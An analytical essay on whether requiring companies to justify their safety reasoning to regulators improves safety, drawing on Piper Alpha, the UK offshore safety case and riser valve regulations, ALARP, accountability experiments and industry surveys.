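# Does Requiring Developers to Justify Their Safety Reasoning to Regulators Improve Safety?

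## Two ways of regulating a hazard, and the claim to be tested

Safety regulation limits how much danger companies may create for their workers and the public. Some rules specify the technical measures a company must take, while others require the company to work out for itself what could go wrong and defend its reasoning, in writing, to a regulator. British authorities have required such written justifications from nuclear plants, chemical works and oil platforms, and the same idea is now under discussion for developers of advanced AI. Supporters believe that people who must justify a design think harder about it, and that this leads to fewer accidents.

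The British government applied both methods to one hazard in the North Sea within four years. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and killed 167 men. Paterson (2011) recounts in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* that the permit system meant to keep equipment out of use until its maintenance was finished broke down between shifts, and gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms that shared pipelines with Piper Alpha kept pumping, which fed the fires. A pipeline connects to a platform through a riser, the section of pipe that runs up from the seabed, and a broken riser can burn for as long as the pipeline holds fuel.

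In June 1989 the UK government prescribed a specific safeguard for risers. The *Offshore Installations (Emergency Pipe-line Valve) Regulations 1989* require every riser to have a valve that can block the flow. A signal holds the valve open, and if the signal fails, the valve shuts automatically. On most fixed platforms it must sit above the highest wave that can reasonably be expected, and otherwise as near the foot of the riser as is practicable. Someone must inspect it every three months and partly close it by hand every six. Owners of existing pipelines had until the end of 1990 to comply, and checking whether they had done so took little more than counting valves. Hansard (1991) records a minister telling Parliament that companies had fitted or moved 164 of the 192 valves by 31 March 1991.

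The UK Government's *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, in force from May 1993, took a different approach to the riser. The operator of each platform had to write a safety case that described the platform's dangerous pipelines, among much else, and demonstrated that the operator had identified every major hazard, evaluated the risks and reduced them as far as was reasonably practicable. The platform could not operate until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, had accepted the safety case. The operator now had to justify its choice between relying on one valve in the riser and adding another on the seabed.

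### Types of rule

Prescriptive regulation states which technical measures a company must take. The valve regulations are a nearly pure example. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996), a lecture by the Scottish judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, describes an older one. In 1862 a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later Parliament required at least two outlets for every seam.

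Performance-based regulation sets a result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, gives an example from the Factories Act 1961: "Every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced." The Act left the factory owner to decide which parts were dangerous and what sort of fence would do. British writers usually call such rules "goal-setting".

Management-based regulation requires a company to analyse its own risks and plan how to reduce them. Typical commands, according to the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, include "Engage in threat and risk analysis" and the duty to revise a safety plan at regular intervals. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* distinguishes types of regulation by whether a rule commands a means or an end, and whether it concerns one component of the problem or the whole. A rule about valves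 and a rule requiring a plan both command a means, but the first concerns one component while the second directs managers to the whole problem.

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) points out that people often mislabel planning rules as "performance-based". The distinction matters because a company can comply fully with a planning rule, completing every analysis and revising every plan on time, without achieving any safety result.

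A justification requirement is a legal duty to give a regulator reasons and evidence, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough. It adds an examiner to management-based regulation, and the examiner's powers vary. American rules for chemical and petroleum plants require a hazard analysis, but no regulator judges it before the plant starts up, which is why Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, refuses to call them a safety case regime. Under Britain's 1984 rules for chemical sites, the company had to submit its case and inspectors could keep asking for improvements, but they never formally accepted it. From 1993, British offshore installations could not operate unless the regulator had accepted their case. Barrell (1992), then head of HSE's new offshore division, defended this step in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, arguing that it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration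 of safety and then decline to decide whether it had succeeded.

Real regimes mix all of these. The UK Government kept the valve rule after the switch to safety cases, writing it almost unchanged into a schedule of the 1996 pipeline regulations. The National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* reports the same mixture in the United States, Canada and Norway. An accepted safety case also becomes something like a prescriptive rule, since an operator who departs from its procedures commits an offence. Cullen called this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". So nobody can compare a country that relies only on rules with one that relies only on operators' safety arguments. But we can ask how much safety the duty to justify adds, and whether the regulator could have improved safety more by putting the same effort into ordering specific fixes. The answers probably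 differ between industries.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, take this definition from the British Ministry of Defence. The parts are a claim, the evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. Real cases can run to thousands of documents. An invented fragment about a gas riser fits in five lines:

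- Claim: a fire at the gas riser will not kill people in the living quarters.
- Setting: at most 120 people aboard, pipeline at its present pressure.
- Argument: the shutdown valve cuts off the gas, what is left above the valve burns out in 20 minutes, and the wall of the quarters withstands fire for 60.
- Evidence: two years of valve test records.
- Evidence: a calculation of the gas left above the valve, and a furnace test of the wall.

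The layout makes it easier to see where to push. The test records come from a valve in good order on a calm day, while on Piper Alpha the first explosion knocked out emergency systems. Would the valve and the wall survive the blast that started the fire? And what if the riser breaks below the valve, where closing it does nothing? The fragment leaves that hazard out altogether, and no amount of evidence for its other lines would repair the omission. (The government had seen the problem too. When the Energy Secretary announced the valve rule, according to Hansard (1989), he promised further regulations on isolating pipelines at the seabed.)

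In Britain, companies must reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The test goes back to a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Lord Justice Asquith said that the mine owner had to weigh the risk, before any accident, against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner was excused from taking further measures only if the burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

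Suppose a measure costs C and prevents harm worth B. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the measure is worth taking when C is less than B. Under ALARP, the company must take it unless C exceeds k times B, where k is well above 1. A fire wall that costs £3 million and prevents £2 million of expected harm fails the ordinary test, but under ALARP the operator would very likely have to build it. The company bears the burden of proof, as Barrell stressed.

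The legal test doesn't specify a value for k. Hopkins says courts rely on good industry practice, but even following that is not a guaranteed defence if a safer method was practicable. The British Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's interim report (2025) passed on complaints that the way companies and regulators interpret the vague term "reasonably practicable" leads to risk aversion and discourages debate. The taskforce's final report asked ministers to direct regulators on the meaning of ALARP. The government has accepted all the report's recommendations, and the reforms are due by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

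### From rules to demonstration

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required every plant to hold a licence, and a standard condition of the licence was an adequate safety case. The broader turn against detailed rules came in 1972, when a government committee under Lord Robens reported on health and safety at work. It found 30 Acts and some 500 sets of regulations in force. It considered them too numerous and elaborate, and focused too much on physical conditions and too little on how people organised the work. It also thought that so much law gave employers the impression that safety was the government's job. In 1974, Parliament responded by imposing general duties on every employer. An explosion at Flixborough in England (1974) and a toxic release at Seveso in Italy (1976) then led to safety cases for chemical sites.

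In the offshore industry, by contrast, an inquiry called for a detailed statutory code after the drilling rig *Sea Gem* sank in 1965, killing thirteen people. Officials issued eleven sets of regulations between 1972 and 1980. The set on well control, arguably the most important, came last, after several of the largest North Sea fields had been producing for years. Paterson reads this as evidence that rule-writers cannot keep up with an industry that knows more than they do and keeps changing its technology.

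Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha, published in November 1990, made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury* quotes him as saying in 2013 that he had expected the inquiry to be about hardware but found that the management of safety bore on every part of it. He argued against relying on detailed rules because they encouraged a compliance mentality, in which managers checked that they had followed the rules and looked no further. He also argued that rules about single components dealt poorly with dangers that arise when components interact, as they had on Piper Alpha. A regulator could not manage a platform's safety from day to day, so the operator had to remain responsible for it. He wanted the safety case to assure the operator first and the regulator second.

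In his 1996 lecture he granted that specific, prescriptive rules are easier to understand and to enforce consistently, and he thought they were right wherever there is only one acceptable way to meet a safety objective.

His diagnosis is persuasive as an account of Piper Alpha, but the disaster was a poor test of prescriptive rules because they were badly enforced. The Department of Energy both licensed oil production and policed its safety, and its inspections of the platform were, in Cullen's words, "superficial to the point of being of little use". The disaster doesn't show what well-enforced rules would have done, and Wilkinson, who supports safety cases, notes that inspectors with detailed regulations on power presses were credited with a dramatic fall in accidents with those machines.

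### The claim, link by link

Supporters of safety cases say the main benefit comes from preparing them. Wilkinson argues that the operator already knows the installation better than any regulator, and that the duty to write the case is meant to deepen that knowledge. On this view, the company looks for hazards it would otherwise have missed, finds them, and changes the design or the way it operates. The regulator catches the hazards that remain, and accidents fall.

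Some invented numbers show how the links combine. Suppose nobody has noticed a hazard, and the company has a 70% chance of looking in the right place, a 70% chance of then recognising the hazard, and a 70% chance of then acting. The company removes the hazard about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the regulator catches a quarter of the hazards the company leaves in place, the total rises to about 51%. But the regulator mostly reads what the company has written. If reviewers never spot a hazard that the document omits, they add almost nothing here, and the total stays near 34%. Either total then has to beat what a well-chosen valve rule would have achieved.

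Each link needs a different kind of evidence. Experiments can test whether people who expect to explain themselves search more widely or put the extra effort into defending what they had already decided. A list of hazards that a company first identified while preparing its safety case would be evidence that the process helps find them, while an accident from a hazard missing from an accepted case would be evidence against this. Changes to equipment and procedures are easier to document. Wilkinson describes an operator that, while writing its case, found long runs of pressure-relief pipe without shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. This example supports both the finding and the changing links, but an advocate chose it, and it doesn't show whether an ordinary inspection would have found the same pipes.

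Evidence that the regulator's review improves safety would come from safety cases that reviewers rejected, or that companies changed under questioning, in ways that mattered for safety. Acceptance alone proves little, since HSE's guidance on *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* states that it "does not mean that the installation is safe".

A fall in accidents is the result everyone cares about and the hardest to measure. Suppose a region has one disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha every twenty years on average, disasters occur independently, and a new rule is meant to halve their rate. The chance of twenty years without a disaster would be 37% if the rule did nothing and 61% if it worked, so such a period would be weak evidence for the rule. If the rule did nothing, the chance of a disaster-free period would fall below 5% only after about sixty years. Even if the rule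 halved the rate, there would be only a 22% chance of going that long without a disaster.

Within a few years of Piper Alpha, the government had made other changes besides introducing the safety case. It had required the valves, moved responsibility for safety out of the Department of Energy and, according to Barrell, pledged to raise the offshore regulator's budget from £13 million to £35 million. Even if deaths fell steeply, researchers could not tell which change was responsible without a comparison group of similar platforms that the new rule did not cover. They can instead count smaller, more common events such as gas leaks, but they must then assume that whatever prevents leaks also prevents the rare explosion.

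## What experiments show about people who must justify their decisions

Supporters of safety cases assume that people who expect to defend a decision will think harder about it. Psychologists have been testing that assumption since the 1970s, mostly on students and mostly with questions far from engineering. They call the expectation of having to explain one's judgement to someone else "accountability". *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce errors of judgement, leave them unchanged or make them worse. Much depends on when people learn that they will have to explain themselves and on what they know about their audience.

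### An experiment on opinions

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested timing and audience together. The experimenters asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies: quotas for minority groups, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. One group expected to remain anonymous. The others signed their names and expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some of them were told nothing about this partner's politics, while the rest were told that the partner was either a consistent liberal or a consistent conservative.

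Half the people in each group had five minutes to write down their thoughts on an issue and then marked their position on a set of scales. The other half marked the scales first. Everyone knew from the start whether they would have to explain themselves. Those who had to explain themselves also knew that their partner would see their marks. So the two halves differed only in whether they wrote down their thoughts before or after committing to a position.

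Two coders scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7, regardless of which side a person took. Nobody scored 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric and that civilised societies do not kill scored 1. Someone torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3. A 5 went to someone who explained why victims and criminals see the matter differently and supported the penalty only for especially vicious crimes with no doubt about guilt.

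| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, stand taken first | Opinion, thoughts written first | Opinion, stand taken first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Partner of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal partner | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative partner | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

(Opinions run from 1, most conservative, to 7, most liberal.)

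People produced the most complex thoughts when they wrote before taking a position, for a partner they knew nothing about. Because they could not guess what the partner wanted to hear, they had to prepare for objections from either side. Tetlock and his co-authors call this pre-emptive self-criticism, which means looking for objections to one's own view before a critic can raise them.

People who knew the partner's politics had the easier option of agreeing. Their opinions moved about 0.7 points towards a liberal partner and 0.4 towards a conservative one, and their thinking grew little more complex. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock described a version of this that he calls an elastic-band shift, in which people adopt their audience's view and return to their own once the audience has gone. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral dissertation on accountability, gives a workplace example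 of such conformity, in which managers inflate staff appraisals because they will have to face the employee.

For safety regulation, the most important result is that people who took a stand first and expected to defend it wrote simpler thoughts (1.32 to 1.47) than those who took a stand but expected to defend nothing (1.64). They engaged in defensive bolstering, spending their effort on reasons why they were right. Taking a stand did not simplify thinking by itself, since anonymous people wrote equally complex thoughts before and after doing so. Thinking became simpler only when people had both taken a stand and expected to answer for it. These people had known from the start that they would have to explain themselves, so early warning did not prevent the effect.

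The effects are real but modest. Even the highest-scoring group averaged only 2.05, about halfway between seeing one side of a question and seeing two. On tuition fees, the gain from an unknown partner was too small to be statistically reliable. More important, capital punishment has no correct answer, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the people who thought in more complex ways reached better conclusions.

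### When more thought helps and when it hurts

Other experiments used tasks in which some answers were better than others. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, summarise several from earlier in the decade. People deciding a legal case who expected to justify their judgement remembered the evidence better and did not give undue weight to what they read first. According to Sluga, this worked only if they learned of the requirement before they began to evaluate the evidence. In another experiment, people predicted how others had answered a personality test. Those who expected to justify their predictions were more accurate, and their confidence was more realistic.

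Tetlock and Boettger then looked for a task where the same habits would do harm. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grades of a student called Robert. The university average was 3.0. Some learned only how many hours a week Robert studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated one person for longer than two months. In a separate test, at least four students in five had rated such details useless for predicting grades.

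Students who expected no follow-up interview put Robert 0.58 points away from the average when they knew only his study hours, and 0.32 points away when they also had the useless details. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. Among students who expected to be interviewed about their reasoning, the useless details reduced the distance from 0.62 to 0.11. These students had worked so hard on the useless details that the study hours barely affected their predictions. One decided that short romances were a sign of emotional instability, which would mean poor grades, and another took Robert's cheerfulness for superficiality.

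When the extra facts were relevant and pointed the same way as the study hours, the students who expected an interview made predictions further from the average than the others did (0.78 points against 0.67), so caution alone does not explain their behavior. They used more of the information they were given but were no better at judging which parts mattered. A safety case may list hundreds of hazards, and an engineer who feels obliged to discuss each one could easily give too little weight to the one that would destroy the platform.

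Tetlock and Mellers (2011) list further harms in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter of advice for American intelligence agencies. People who must answer for their decisions sometimes fall for plausible but false reasoning, avoid risk and ambiguity indiscriminately, or put more resources into a failing project. (Sluga notes that a later attempt to replicate the last of these failed.) Tetlock and Mellers also point out that pressure from above can change which errors people make without making them better at reading the evidence. An analyst who is afraid of missing a country that is building nuclear weapons will accuse more innocent countries. That trade may be worth making in safety work, since a false alarm costs money and a missed hazard can kill people. But a regulator could get the same caution by ordering wider safety margins instead.

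### Whether judgements become more accurate

A regulator who reads a safety case judges the company's reasoning, because the regulator can't wait for an accident to show whether it was right. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability, in which people answer only for their results. Several experiments have compared the two.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments. In the task that Sluga later repeated, participants played a marketing manager and learned to predict the popularity of phones that differed in colour, size, shape and keyboard layout, with feedback after each prediction. Some participants knew that the experimenters would grade them on how well they could justify a prediction, and others knew that they would be graded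 only on accuracy. The people graded on their reasoning predicted better when each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity, but not when the effect of one feature depended on another.

De Langhe and colleagues' explanation is that having to justify a judgement helps people weigh features one at a time. It doesn't help them compare a new case as a whole with cases they remember, which is how people often cope when features interact. This is awkward for supporters of safety cases, because Lord Cullen wanted them partly to address dangers that arise when components interact. But engineers have an advantage over the phone-raters because they can draw a diagram of the interactions and calculate with it.

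Sluga repeated the simple version with volunteers from the same pool and nearly the same instructions. The measured advantage of being graded on reasoning was about half its original size, and the statistical evidence was too weak to show whether it was real.

Neither study included people who were not held accountable for anything, and a regulator needs that comparison to decide whether to require justifications at all. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) included such a group. In the first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale up to 50, from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. They practised on 25 bugs, judging each one ten times, and saw the right answer after every estimate. One group also had to justify 20 of its estimates, chosen at random,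 clearly enough for a stranger to arrive at the same figure. Everyone then judged new bugs without feedback. The typical error was 6.2 among those who had written justifications and 5.5 among those who had not. In a second experiment, with 110 people and a simpler rule connecting a bug's features to its poison, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8.

Those gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't favour justification. The results of the second experiment's final test were about eleven times as likely if justifying made no difference as if it helped. People felt less sure of an estimate just after justifying it, but this wore off by the next bug. Those who wrote better justifications were no more accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability may have looked good in earlier studies because outcome accountability made people's judgement worse. They also say people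 may lack the insight into their own judgement needed to correct it, which is one reason a duty to explain can have no effect.

The experiment may have been too weak a test. Participants justified fewer than one in ten of their estimates, to a reader they never met. They also earned money for accuracy, so even those who wrote no justifications had a reason to concentrate. The payment makes the comparison more relevant to industry, since an oil company has reasons to avoid an explosion whether or not a regulator asks it to justify its decisions.

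In a much longer experiment, outcome accountability worked better than process accountability. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes a tournament, sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, in which 1,850 volunteers forecast world events for ten months. One of the 137 questions was whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before 2015. The experimenters judged one group only on accuracy, another only on process, and a third equally on both. The process score combined other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations with a count of good habits, such as updating forecasts often.

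Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability a forecaster gave each answer and the truth, counted as 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 75% to the right answer out of two scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125, and a fifty-fifty guess scores 0.5. The pooled forecasts scored 0.28 for people judged on accuracy, 0.33 for people judged on process and 0.30 for people judged on both. On a question with two answers, these scores are equivalent to giving the right one 63%, 59% and 61%. Forecasters who were not held accountable scored 0.41, but they are a poor comparison because the researchers recruited them separately and gave them no feedback. The gap between the accuracy and process groups was smaller for individual forecasters than for pooled forecasts.

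However, explanations by the people judged on process led readers to change their own forecasts more often, 10.6% of the time against 8.2% for explanations by people judged on accuracy. A change improved the reader's accuracy by about the same amount in either case, so readers gained more overall from the people judged on process, who had practised explaining. This suggests that a safety case could help the crew who read it more than the engineers who write it. It also means that a regulator shouldn't take a persuasive document as a sign that its writers judge risks unusually well.

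Forecasters in the tournament learned the answer to a question about three times a month, while a platform manager may go a whole career without a major accident. Regulators can't hold companies to account for outcomes that rare, but they could copy the mixed scheme, which did almost as well as judging forecasters on accuracy alone. To do so, they could track gas leaks and failed valve tests as well as review the written argument.

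Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments on 1,080 people, including the forecasting tournament and one of the phone studies. Overall, they found no reliable difference between judging people on process and judging them on outcomes. When they divided the experiments by task difficulty, judging process worked better for simple tasks, by 0.96 standard deviations, and judging outcomes worked better for complex ones, by 0.48.

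That would be a problem for safety cases, which deal with very complex systems, but the division between simple and complex tasks looks unreliable. The raters scored inventing ideas for a new product as the simplest task of all and predicting the popularity of phones as one of the most complex. Results also varied enormously within each category. The list of experiments seems to contain an error as well. Its group sizes add up to 1,362, apparently because one experiment is listed with the tournament's numbers. Sharon and colleagues compared only process accountability with outcome accountability, so their analysis doesn't show whether justification is better than no justification.

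### What the experiments predict for regulation

The evidence on whether having to justify decisions makes people more accurate is weak and mixed. There is somewhat stronger evidence that it matters when people are asked for a justification and whether they know what their audience wants to hear. If these findings apply to regulation, a regulator should ask for a company's safety argument while the design is still easy to change, and should not reveal which answer it prefers.

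Advance notice alone does not prevent bolstering. In the 1989 experiment, people knew from the beginning that they would have to explain themselves, but those who took a position before writing out their thoughts still bolstered that position. A company is in the same situation if it knows a safety case is due in three years, settles the design in the first year and writes the case in the third. So the regulator needs to see the first analysis while the alternatives are still open, before the company announces its choice.

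Many safety cases can't meet this condition because they cover something that has already been built. The British rules of 1992 applied to platforms that had stood in the North Sea for years, and the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, an aircraft that had flown for three decades, became a notorious example of bolstering. The operator of an old platform still has some choices to make, such as whether to add a valve on the seabed. The experiments suggest that having to justify its decisions would improve the operator's thinking about those choices more than its thinking about whether the platform is safe at all.

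An unpredictable audience is harder to arrange, because regulators publish guidance, deal with the same companies for decades and have to treat like cases alike. A consultant who has written twenty accepted safety cases knows what the next one should look like. Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability "can readily ossify into bureaucratic rituals", in which people put their effort into looking rigorous.

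Requiring a justification makes most sense when the regulator doesn't know the right answer, and in those cases a company that copies the regulator's opinion will copy its mistakes too. When the regulator does know the answer, it can simply order it, as the British government did with the riser valves. A regulator can be open about its standards without revealing its questions, much as an examiner publishes the syllabus but keeps the exam paper secret. Every company knows that a safety regulator wants low risk, but it needn't know which hazard the inspectors will ask about.

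### From students to companies

In most of these experiments, people worked alone on an invented task and justified their decisions to someone with no power over them. A company's team writes a safety case over months, often with consultants, for a regulator who may be able to stop production. Those stakes give the company more reason to look for weaknesses in its design, but also more reason to defend what it has already paid for. Tetlock and colleagues cite a business simulation by Fox and Staw (1979) which suggests that people under such pressure defend what they have already invested in. Decision-makers put the most money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

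A company also controls the evidence. The students who read about Robert couldn't hide facts from the interviewer, whereas a regulator mostly sees the hazards and test results that the company chose to write down. And the person explaining a decision may not have made it. An engineer justifying a design that managers settled a year earlier may feel no attachment to it, but also has little power to change it.

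An engineer who must justify safety decisions to a regulator also answers to managers, and the two may want different things. Green, Visser and Tetlock (2000), in *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, studied how people respond to such conflicting demands. People either worked out a complex compromise, which is what a regulator would hope for, or avoided the decision by passing it to someone else, putting it off or leaving the situation.

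Experiments on working professionals are rare. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, recruited staff from several advertising agencies and simulated the meetings where they choose advertisements. The staff first gave private opinions of 12 advertisements, then received market research and predicted how much consumers would like each advertisement. Some expected that they would have to justify their predictions, and Brown also varied how informative the research was.

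The professionals handled weak evidence better than the students who read about Robert. When the research was uninformative, those who expected to justify themselves relied more on their own judgement. But having to justify themselves also widened the differences between departments. Research and account staff, whose bosses like numbers, gave the research more weight than colleagues who had nothing to justify. Creative staff, whose department values empathy and personal judgement, gave it less. Brown uses the term "policy bolstering" for this tendency to fall back on the style of reasoning that one's own department respects. If engineers behave the same way, the regulator is only one of their audiences, and perhaps not the most important.

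Expecting to justify themselves also made the advertising staff more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. The students, by contrast, became less confident, both when they expected an interview about Robert and just after they justified an estimate about a bug. If companies resemble the agencies in this respect, writing a safety case could make managers more confident that a platform is safe without making them better at judging its safety.

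## What companies did differently when they had to write a safety case

British oil companies had until the end of November 1995 to get a safety case accepted for every installation already in the North Sea. While the companies were still writing them, HSE hired researchers from Aberdeen University to find out whether the work was changing how the companies managed safety. Between February and April 1995, the researchers interviewed 78 managers from 16 oil and gas companies, five drilling companies and four contractors. The managers included company board members and people who ran individual platforms. HSE published the results in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

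### What the managers reported

Managers overwhelmingly approved of the regulations but disagreed about what the regulations had changed. Nine of the 21 oil and drilling companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems (the formal arrangements for who is responsible for safety, how people carry out dangerous work and who checks it). Ten of the other 12 said the main influence had been Lord Cullen's report.

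These two influences are hard to separate because Cullen's report recommended the safety case two years before it became law. A company that overhauled its safety management in 1991 may have been following Cullen's advice or preparing for a duty it expected. The duty may therefore have affected more than the nine companies counted. It may also have affected fewer, since managers in the same company sometimes disagreed about whether the regulations had prompted a change.

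The managers said that quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents will happen and how many people they will kill, had identified risks they hadn't known about and had helped them rank the rest. The published summary of the interviews doesn't list the new risks or give their number, so we can't tell whether an ordinary engineering review would have found them too. Some managers had trouble accepting calculations that conflicted with their own experience, and finding a real hazard doesn't make a company safer if its managers don't believe the hazard exists. But their doubts may have been justified, because HSE itself had questions about the models and data behind the figures.

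Most companies hired outside specialists to do the calculations, mainly because they lacked the expertise or the staff. If the main benefit of a safety case comes from preparing it, as supporters say, some of that benefit went to the consultants. By 1995 many companies were bringing the work in-house, partly because their own specialists understood the operation better and would still be there to answer questions after the report was finished. This change is better evidence that companies valued the work than praise in an interview, since a company that only wanted a document for the regulator would have had less reason to switch.

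One manager told the researchers, "The Safety Case Regulations forced us to go back to first principles." Others said knowing HSE would test their case had started useful debates inside the company. This is close to what Tetlock and his colleagues call pre-emptive self-criticism. HSE suggested that this self-criticism might improve safety as much as the inspectors' review of the finished case, or even more, but had no measurement of the effect.

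Most of these companies were writing safety cases for existing platforms, so they had made their main design choices long before. New platforms needed a safety case at the design stage. HSE had received only 13 of these design-stage cases by March 1995 and complained that some had come too late for its assessment to influence the project much.

Many managers complained about the paperwork, which burdened offshore supervisors as well as the people writing the case. Drilling managers said the regulations dealt with the dangers of production platforms and had little to do with their work. One manager objected to writing a separate case for each of the company's installations when some were identical in design, work that mostly involves copying.

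### What the workforce noticed

The Aberdeen researchers also surveyed offshore workers on their way to the platforms, mostly at heliports, and got 1,102 questionnaires back. More than 80% of the workers thought managers and crews paid more attention to safety than they had before 1988. That comparison starts before Piper Alpha, so it includes everything the disaster changed. Workers saw rather less change over the year before the survey, when many companies were working on their safety cases.

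Of the workers asked, 42% had noticed changes in how their installation was managed since the start of 1993. The figure was 53% among those who had worked on the same installation for at least a year. About 70% of the changes workers listed had made them feel safer.

More than nine in ten workers could pick out a correct definition of a safety case. Yet almost a quarter believed that safety cases were instructions from HSE to make improvements, and more than a fifth thought HSE was responsible for producing them. Few had taken an active part in the work. Even among safety representatives, 19% seemed not to know that managers had a legal duty to consult them. Low involvement weakens the search for hazards, because the workers who hand over work permits between shifts know how the handover is really done.

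Requiring an accepted safety case made 72% of workers more confident that their employers were managing the risks, and only eight workers felt less confident. But workers who weren't sure who had written the safety case could not easily judge whether it deserved their confidence.

### How far to trust the praise

When they were surveyed, the companies were waiting for HSE, which had commissioned the survey, to decide whether they could keep operating. The researchers chose the companies themselves and didn't tell HSE which ones they were, and the managers criticised enough of the regime to suggest that they were speaking freely. But 19 of the companies had committed about £1 billion to complying with the regulations by the end of 1995, and their managers would probably have been reluctant to conclude that the money was wasted.

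Later evidence also consists mostly of opinions. In 2003 the consultancy Vectra Group reviewed the literature on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of British safety cases, and *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes its conclusions. Vectra found good support for the view that the regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, and reported that some organisations had never before thought about their operations in such a structured way. Opinions on whether safety culture had improved were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits were worth the cost. Wilkinson is not neutral, since he helped develop the British regime while working at HSE. But he agrees with Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose criticism he is answering, that there have been few rigorous studies.

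Vectra's point about a first structured look is believable, but it supports justification requirements less than it seems to. Companies that had already examined their operations would have gained less, and the benefit of a first look comes only once. A rule that required a hazard analysis without involving the regulator in it, like the American rules for chemical plants, could have prompted the same first look.

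HSE asked the offshore industry again in 2019. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations*, reports that 20 of 21 company respondents, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to manage major accident hazards. Burger concluded from these answers that the regime had achieved its objective. A few dozen opinions are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially as HSE reached the companies through trade associations in an industry that had helped design the system. The one company respondent who disagreed argued that the whole safety management system controls the hazards, not "just one safety case that few people read". Burger gave this little weight because no one else said anything similar. However, participants in workshops and interviews generally felt that safety cases kept growing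 and were becoming less usable, which is a related complaint.

The railways offer a useful comparison because Britain later dropped their safety case rules. The government had introduced them in 1994, as it broke up and privatised the national railway. HSE's *Evaluation of The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations* examined their effects on rail safety and on the companies, and tried to establish what conditions were like before 1994. Sujan and colleagues later reviewed safety cases in six British industries and found little published evidence that the rules had made the railways much safer. People in the industry thought parts of the process added value, but so much else changed with privatisation that nobody could isolate the rules' effect.

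In 2006 new regulations replaced the railway safety case. The *Second post implementation review of the ROGS* lists their aims, which included less bureaucratic safety certification and more on-site inspection of whether operators were controlling their risks. In *Railways and other guided transport systems* (2016), the Regulatory Policy Committee, which examines the government's reviews of its own rules, cited industry evidence that the new regulations had "raised standards in safety management and record keeping". So railway companies praised the rules that replaced safety cases in much the same terms that oil companies had used for safety cases. Companies may approve of any regime that makes them organise their safety work, and a survey about only one regime can't rule that out.

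Sujan and colleagues concluded that industries had adopted safety cases because spelling out the reasoning seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit, not because anyone had shown that it worked better. They also described ways a company can write a safety case without much thought. Some car makers used theirs to store documents that the development process had already produced. A chemical company might pay a consultancy for a standard report and take little part in reviewing its own risks. Conlin, Brabazon and Lee, in *Exploring the role and content of the safety case*, accept that goal-setting rules prompt companies to reconsider how they manage safety, but note that safety cases commonly describe a company's equipment and management systems. A company can do this accurately without asking how either might fail.

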